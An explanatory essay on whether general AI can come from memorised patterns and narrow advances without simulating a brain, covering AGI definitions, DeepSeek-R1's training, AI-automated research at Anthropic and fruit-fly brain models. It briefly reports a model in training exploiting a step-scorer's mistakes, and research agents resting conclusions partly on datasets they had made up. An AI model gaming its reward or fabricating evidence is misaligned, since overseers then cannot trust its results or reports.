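# Whether general AI can come from narrow progress and memorised patterns, without simulating a brain

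## Two questions about the route to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks people can. A narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or, in the case of DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predicting the structure of proteins. The systems that are now arguably general are very large neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, and researchers disagree about whether this approach can lead to AGI.

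One side of the dispute holds that neural networks mostly store patterns from their training data, and that enough stored patterns may amount to general intelligence. The other holds that no quantity of stored patterns will be enough, and that a general AI needs something more, perhaps a simulated brain or some other structure that today's networks lack. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of abstract reasoning, bluntly made the sceptical case in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted. He said that language models work by "memorization and interpolation", which is useful for known tasks but fails when a task requires adapting to something new. The models have changed a great deal since February 2024, so his remark is better read as a statement of the sceptical position than as a description of current systems.

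### What a neural network does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes outputs from the previous layer, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Neural networks take their name from biology but only slightly resemble the brain. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* quotes an MIT News report that describes them as "loosely modeled" on the brain's organisation. The report covers MIT researchers who analysed more than 11,000 networks and urged neuroscientists to be more careful in treating them as models of the brain.

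A training program sets the network's parameters, starting from random numbers. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates which direction of change in each parameter would shrink the error. It then changes every parameter a little in that direction and repeats the process with many more examples. Developers then measure the network on a test set, a collection of examples that they kept out of training, because a network can score perfectly on its training examples by storing the answers. For example, a network that outputs 82 when given 47 + 35 may have stored that sum or learned to add. Testing it on a sum that never occurred in the training data is more informative. Generalisation is correct performance on such new cases. Memorisation is, roughly, storing information about particular examples.

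A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, which may be a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further, for example on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The central operation of a transformer is attention. At each position in the text, the network computes how much weight to give other positions, then uses those weights to combine information from them. In "Maria lent Tom the book and he lost it", the calculation at "it" can give most weight to "book".

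A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it problems whose answers a computer can check, then adjust its parameters to make the successful chains of steps more likely. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so it can use far more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. This complicates the picture of a model as a store of patterns, because even if every step came from a stored pattern, the whole chain might be one that nobody had written before.

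### Copying the brain and storing patterns

The simple version of the dispute combines two separate questions. The first is whether the design of a general AI must copy the brain, and the second is whether storing enough patterns is a mechanism that can produce intelligence.

Even if networks only store patterns, storing patterns is not intelligence, and the brain is the only general intelligence we know of, it doesn't follow that we should simulate a brain. There may be many designs that do more than store patterns and still look nothing like a brain. People confuse the two questions when they treat brain simulation as the conclusion of those premises.

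Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, holds roughly this view. In a Royal Society talk covered by R&D World, he called the models "deeply flawed imitators" and argued that they often go wrong on things unlike their training data. He wants a hybrid system instead, with separate modules that work in different ways. He takes the idea of separate parts from the study of the mind, but he isn't proposing to simulate neurons, and his favourite AI system, AlphaFold 3, doesn't simulate a brain.

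Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes the optimistic side in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026. He grants that a language model, like a chess engine, trains on one specific task, but he thinks predicting the next word is special because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig had already announced the arrival of AGI, on the grounds that models could do things they had no direct training for. He also doesn't think the models got there in the brain's way. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, but he finds no clean separation between a model's linguistic and reasoning abilities.

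The answers to the two questions are therefore independent, and all four combinations are at least coherent.

| | Storing patterns can produce general intelligence | Storing patterns cannot produce it |
|---|---|---|
| **A general AI need not copy the brain** | Agüera y Arcas comes nearest | Marcus |
| **A general AI must copy the brain** | The brain is itself a store of patterns, but only its particular way of storing them works (no clear holder) | Only a simulated brain would have what the networks lack (no clear holder) |

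Agüera y Arcas is an imperfect fit, since a network with real knowledge of the world has arguably done more than store patterns. He and Chollet disagree about whether today's networks only store patterns, a factual question that the table leaves out. The capacity to store patterns need not be a handicap. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern speculates that networks with many more parameters than they need could, under the right training, be a route to true generalisation.

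It is much harder to name anyone who argues that a general AI must copy the brain. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher leans slightly towards that view in George Musser's Scientific American article *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. She compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife with many functions, which would make a large language model "a really great corkscrew". Her comparison suggests that a language model on its own lacks perception, navigation and social judgment, but not that these abilities must work as they do in the brain. Developers already supply some of the missing abilities by other means, and Musser notes that current language models can call on other computational modules where they are weak.

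### Definitions of general intelligence

Some of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means. It is easy to confuse how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, in Musser's comparison, were barely articulate but general. The "Levels of AGI" framework of Morris and colleagues uses the same two axes, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises as depth (performance on specific tasks) and breadth (across tasks). Authors choose different thresholds of depth and breadth for calling a system AGI.

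Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. They insisted that it should not depend on particular senses or goals, or on any kind of hardware, "such as silicon or biological neurons". Because nobody can explain a task in words to an arbitrary machine, they borrowed the method of animal experiments, which use rewards to guide behaviour. Their measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in each computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects that appeal to simplicity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation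 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can get ever closer to the score but never produce it exactly. The measure also sets no threshold for general intelligence, so it cannot determine whether AGI has arrived.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and adapts human tests to score each ability from 0 to 10%. The pass mark for AGI is a total of 100%.

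| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

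The zeros for long-term memory storage don't contradict the claim that these networks store too much, because Hendrycks and colleagues use that category to test whether a system keeps learning from recent experience and retains what it learns. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training has no built-in way to do this. The reasoning scores bear more directly on the dispute, because those tests are meant to be unsolvable using only previously learned schemas. GPT-4 scored 8% for knowledge and 0% for reasoning, which is about what one would expect from a system that only stores patterns. GPT-5's scores don't fit that description, provided the reasoning problems were new to it.

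Under this definition, a system has to do well everywhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore concludes that the systems in the 2025 study do not pass, but it criticises the definition for leaving open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. The newsletter One Useful Thing uses a looser definition, under which AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. Its *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) judges Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

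The choice of definition also affects the answers to both questions in the table. If intelligence is performance, as it is for Legg and Hutter, then it does not in principle require a brain, and a store of patterns would count as intelligent if it performed well across enough environments. Whether any store could do that is a separate question. If intelligence is instead the ability to learn new things from little experience, stored patterns are almost ruled out by definition. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, reasons this way when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

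### The systems of late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two Lean organisations told the press they were confident the proof was correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had verified it on his own computer (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). Experts still disagree about whether such systems are generally intelligent.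 After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

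Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was replying to Elon Musk's stronger claim that the proof showed superintelligence had arrived. In the post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces, LeCun asked why there were still no fully self-driving cars, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and the companies have billions of hours of data. One user answered that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. Whether the example counts against a claim of AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Driving is not among the computer tasks that One Useful Thing counts, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills. But their scoring gives the enthusiasts little support either, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would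 add no points.

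## Whether advances in narrow systems carry over to general ones

When LeCun asked about self-driving cars, he was in effect asking how much we can learn about other fields from a success in one, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Progress on a narrow task could bring general AI nearer in at least three ways. Engineers might reuse a component of the narrow system, such as its network design. They might reuse only its training method. Or the narrow system might be good enough at programming and research to help people find the next advance, even if no part of the system is used in it.

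### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people mistake improvements in narrow systems for progress towards general AI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. The fallacy is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards general AI since its first programs, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

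The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the objection during the deep-learning boom. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she quotes people who called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 steps towards something much bigger. She also thinks vocabulary is partly to blame for such claims. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally call this "reading" and then assume the program does roughly what a human reader does.

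The argument has four steps:

1. People treat success on one task as a sign that general AI is nearer.
2. This makes sense only if narrow and general AI lie on one continuum.
3. They don't, because general intelligence needs common sense, and a program can get better at chess without gaining any.
4. So success on one task is no evidence of progress towards general AI.

Step 1 is plainly true of many people, but step 2 is too strong. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radios and telephone lines, which are not on a continuum with computing, and other engineers then used the tubes to build the first electronic computers. A narrow success can matter if it produces something that a later system uses. The monkey comparison is persuasive because climbing a tree produces nothing that a rocket engineer can use.

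Good evidence supported step 3 in 2021. Mitchell uses "common sense" to mean basic knowledge of space, time, causality and other agents, together with the ability to form abstractions and analogies. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists, failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on knowledge they weren't aware of having. Neural networks often learned shortcuts, meaning statistical associations that gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Tests on unfamiliar problems would show how far this is still true of 2026 models, but GPT-5's reasoning score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues suggests that at least part of the obstacle has been overcome.

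Success on one task is not *by itself* evidence of general progress. This conclusion is weaker than step 4, but it still holds and is useful. To judge whether a success is evidence of general progress, one has to look at what produced it and whether any of that helped elsewhere. For example, Mitchell credits deep neural networks with advances in speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. These advances show a method carrying over from one narrow task to another, but not yet to general AI.

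### What later systems reused

Deep Blue is one of the clearest examples of a narrow advance that did little to bring general AI closer. IBM built it to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which it did in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had built largely by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Today's language models use neither the chips nor the formula, and the basic technique of searching through moves and replies was decades older than Deep Blue.

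AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won a 2012 contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the test images, against 26% for the runner-up. Its central component, the convolutional layer, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and most language models don't use it. AlexNet's wider influence came from its recipe of training a large network on a large set of examples with graphics chips, which manufacturers had designed for video games. Researchers also reused AlexNet's successors directly, for example by adjusting a network trained on photographs to work with medical scans, but this reuse stayed within vision.

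The transformer better supports the view that narrow advances carry over to general systems. Its designers at Google tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Most earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow. Attention lets a transformer process every position of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips well. In the original design, one half read the source sentence and the other wrote the translation. OpenAI kept the second half for its GPT models, and other researchers adapted the design to images and proteins.

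Almost the whole design carried over, but none of the skill did, because OpenAI trained its models from scratch instead of starting from the parameters of a translation system. The attention calculation contains nothing specific to German, unlike Deep Blue's formula, which was only about chess. This contrast suggests a rough rule that an advance carries over to the extent that it doesn't depend on knowledge of the task.

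DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an intermediate case. One network proposed moves and another, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both to explore promising lines of play. AlphaGo trained first on human games and then on games against itself. AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi entirely through self-play, given only the rules. The same training method worked for all three, but each game needed its own training run and parameters, so the network that had learned Go couldn't play chess. The method also relied on fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner, which most real-world problems don't offer.

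### From board games to reasoning models

As in games, a computer can check an attempt at a mathematics problem when the answer is known. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks and what it could not transfer from games.

DeepSeek started from a language model that had already trained on a very large amount of text. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded each one for correctness and for following the required format. The training algorithm then compared each reward *r* with the others in its group to calculate an "advantage":

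advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, their scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from them. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. It had no worked solutions to imitate during this stage of training.

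Learning from the outcomes of its own attempts worked for AlphaZero and carried over to language models, but the rest of AlphaGo's method did not. DeepSeek's researchers tried splitting answers into parts, using Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations, and training a value model to judge how promising a partial answer was. But the number of possible texts grows much faster than the number of possible games. When they capped how far the search could expand from each point, the model tended to get stuck on solutions that were better only than similar ones. They also found it hard to train a good value model, which AlphaGo had depended on to improve. They had little success with process reward models, which score each intermediate step, because steps are hard to define and to check, and the model in training learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

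DeepSeek adds that these failures don't show that the methods cannot work, and later work supports this view. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for a model of that size at the time, and a 5.7-fold reduction in computing hours. This doesn't show whether the approach is worthwhile in models hundreds of times larger.

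The starting model mattered a great deal too. In DeepSeek's early experiments, the same kind of training brought no meaningful gain on the AIME for models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but substantial gains for models of 32 billion or more. A 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics did improve, so size was not the only factor. Reinforcement learning from checked answers seems to need a model that already succeeds occasionally. Most of the breadth of reasoning models comes from the text they trained on first, so it would be misleading to describe them as game-playing AI that became general.

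DeepSeek's results also give a rare direct measurement of how far gains on checkable problems carry over to other tasks. The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base model, and with the final R1, whose training added sample answers and rewards based on human preferences.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
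| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The gain extended to science questions but not to the two tests in the lower half. V3 had further training in following instructions, which makes the comparison a little unfair to R1-Zero. But the base model, before either kind of further training, had scored 58.6% on the instructions test, so R1-Zero seems to have become worse at following instructions. R1 made up the loss once DeepSeek trained it on those abilities as well.

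### Cases chosen in hindsight

This list is weak evidence of how often narrow advances lead to general ones, because anyone who works backwards from today's language models will find narrow advances that led to them. Including Deep Blue partly corrects for this, and Mitchell's history gives other examples. Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project both attracted large investments in the 1980s, but neither delivered the general abilities people had hoped for.

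A fairer test would use a list written before the outcome was known, such as Mitchell's. In mid-2021 she named three areas that people were citing as progress towards more general AI: transformers trained by prediction, meta-learning (training a system to pick up new tasks quickly) and deep reinforcement learning. She expected the cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue. Five years later, the leading language models depend on the first and third, while meta-learning has had a much smaller role as a separate technique. Two of the three carried over, but these were already the most fashionable areas in the field, so the rate for narrow AI projects in general must be far lower.

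Whether a narrow advance seems to carry over also depends on when one judges it. The perceptron, a very simple neural network from 1958, looked like a dead end after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little it could do, yet every network in this section descends from it. It is therefore risky to call a narrow advance useless, but this example doesn't help predict which of today's advances will matter.

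### A narrow objective is not a narrow competence

Language models are not a clear example of narrow systems becoming general. Their initial training has a single objective, next-token prediction. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. All this training does is reduce the average penalty.

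A language model's training objective is as simple as AlphaZero's objective of winning, but its data is more varied. AlphaZero trained on positions from one board game at a time, whereas a language model trains on text that includes recipes, contracts, computer programs and proofs. The ability to add lowers the penalty for prediction errors after "47 + 35 =", and the ability to translate lowers it on a page that repeats an English paragraph in French. One objective can therefore reward many different skills.

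Training on a broad range of data makes broad competence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Sums make up a tiny fraction of all text, so a model can predict text very well on average and still be poor at arithmetic. How much broad competence a network acquires has to be measured, because it can't be deduced from the training objective. Further training can also make a broad model narrower, as happened to some extent with R1-Zero after about 10,000 steps with narrower rewards.

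This weakens one of Mitchell's examples. Unlike Deep Blue, which did one thing superbly, GPT-3 did many things, most of them badly. Calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence assumes that a broad but shallow ability can become deeper, perhaps mainly through more parameters, data and computation, as the scaling hypothesis claims. It doesn't require assuming that skill at one task leads to skill at others. The first assumption may also be wrong, but the monkey comparison is not an argument against it.

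### AI systems that do AI research

A system that is good only at AI research could help build a general one, even if its own abilities never broadened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. The company says it hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

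Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, while at AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas was at AL5.

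The rise is too large to dismiss, but the company reported the figure itself and used its own model to do the rating. The line between AL3 and AL4 is also a matter of judgment. Since most of the work is rated AL3, a slightly more generous rater could move much of it to AL4.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work rather than how fast the work advances. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times faster overall. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, with human review of code as the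 new bottleneck. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) cites a company risk report from August 2026, in which Anthropic says that AI makes its research significantly faster but that it does not yet believe the research is twice as fast.

Estimates of this kind are hard to get right. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report had overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation.

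*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is one good outside test of whether AI agents can do research from start to finish. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for experiments. The answers weren't on the web, so the agent couldn't look them up. The original authors then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

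The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small datasets, some of which the agents had made up. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on different software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the two questions.

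Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders also had their own preferred approach to each question, and more capable models have come out since. Still, the scores are low enough that bias is unlikely to explain them. They don't contradict Anthropic's index, because a company's records contain many tasks that somebody has already defined, and an agent can lead those without being able to tell whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

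Whether this amounts to a process that feeds itself is a quantitative question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Better AI adds to research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three responses is greater than 1:

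- **Research effort to efficiency.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so they take the ratio of the two growth rates as 1.
- **Efficiency to capability.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The response is about 6.5, which means that a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points.
- **Capability to research effort.** Nobody has measured this properly. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

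Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

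The margin is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as a tenfold gain per year. With that value and all else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold as a result, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher. The 9% is also an average over a year and a half, so it could hide a steep recent rise. The calculation helps identify what would need to be measured, but it doesn't justify confidence in either direction.

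Even a self-sustaining loop need not produce a general AI. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the wider economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could therefore keep getting better at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and software, while improving slowly at everything else. The loop could also stall. If two processes each use half the computation and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double.

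Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow progress could lead to broad progress. A system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. That would address one of the clearest gaps in today's models, their lack of long-term memory. But discovering such an algorithm is different from speeding up a known procedure. It would require choosing which unproven idea to pursue and for how long, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst.

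## What simulating a brain requires and how far it has got

Copying a brain might avoid having to discover a new learning algorithm, because evolution has already produced one that works. Engineers would scan the brain, model its neurons and connections in software, and run the model without needing to understand why it is intelligent. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for doing this with a human brain. The method's clearest successes so far are fruit fly models that cover a small part of what a fly does.

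### Grades of brain model

A brain simulation is any computer model of the activity of biological neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "emulation" for a model that also reproduces the internal causes of the brain's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory, or report that it had none.

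The roadmap grades progress by what the data or the model can do:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Parts list and scan | An inventory of the brain's parts and a complete high-resolution scan |
| 2. Brain database | A software object for every part in the scan |
| 3. Functional emulation | A substantial range of basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
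| 5. Individual emulation | Activity recognisable as that of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |

A general AI made this way would have to learn as people do (grade 4), but it wouldn't need any particular person's memories (grade 5).

A separate scale in the roadmap has eleven levels of biological detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. Level 4 represents individual neurons and their electrical pulses, or spikes. Level 5 adds ion channels and currents within each neuron, and level 6 adds chemical concentrations. Most of the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected an emulation to need detail somewhere between levels 4 and 6.

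That guess depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop mattering individually. Computers have this property, so a program emulating an old games console only has to keep track of the bits and can ignore the currents in the chips. Turbulent fluids don't have it, so a simulation of them has to include small disturbances. Nobody has yet shown which case the brain resembles, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central open question.

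### Wiring, rules and a body

Researchers get the wiring from dead tissue. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

An emulation also needs rules for how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes and for plasticity, the way activity strengthens, weakens or rewires connections. A connectome contains neither set of rules. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses (contact points) between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Researchers have to estimate these from living animals, ideally by switching particular neurons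 on and off while recording the others.

Knowing how a brain is wired has not been enough to simulate it faithfully, even for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers published its connectome, a map of the connections between those neurons, in 1986. Models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has built a faithful emulation. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still.

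Finally, a brain needs sensory input and a body to control. A simulated body in a simulated environment can provide both if the modellers know which neurons connect to which muscles and sense organs.

### A fly brain with one fitted constant

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far wiring could get with a very simple rule for the neurons. They modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain, and treated each one as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Two equations describe how such a neuron changes over time:

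d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

- *v* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane.
- *V* is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV).
- *g* is the input that has recently arrived from other neurons, also in mV.
- *T* is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds.
- *τ* is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades.

With no input, *v* leaks back to its resting value. If inputs push it up to −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, returns to −52 mV and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes *g* in every neuron downstream by a weight *w*:

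*w* = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The connectome supplies the number of synapses. The sign depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which other researchers had predicted for each synapse. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate got −1, so they inhibit their targets, and the rest got +1.

Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. Each spike adds 27.5 mV to *g*, but *g* decays so quickly that *v* rises by only about 4.3 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a single spike is too weak to make the second neuron fire, but two such inputs arriving together would be enough.

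The 0.275 mV was the only constant that Shiu and colleagues fitted themselves. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar is therefore not much of a prediction. But MN9 responded in every simulation with the real connection weights and in only 1 of 100 with the weights randomly shuffled, so the particular wiring clearly mattered.

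The better tests compare the model with results that nobody had used to set the constant. In one of them, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, then did the same in live flies, using light to switch on the neurons. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did make flies extend the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would not activate MN9. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so predicting no effect for every type would have scored 87%. The model's success in finding 10 of those 14 types with one false alarm is more informative than its overall score.

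Across all 164 predictions that they could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106 from this test, the figure is 84%.

One of the model's correct predictions is especially hard to explain by synapse counts alone. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, which suggests that both should activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group.

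The model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, possibly because all the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them. Inhibiting an inhibitory neuron therefore has no effect in the model, whereas in a real brain it can make neurons further along the circuit more active. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When Shiu and colleagues switched glutamate from inhibitory to excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. A model built from a connectome could therefore be badly wrong without correct information about brain chemistry.

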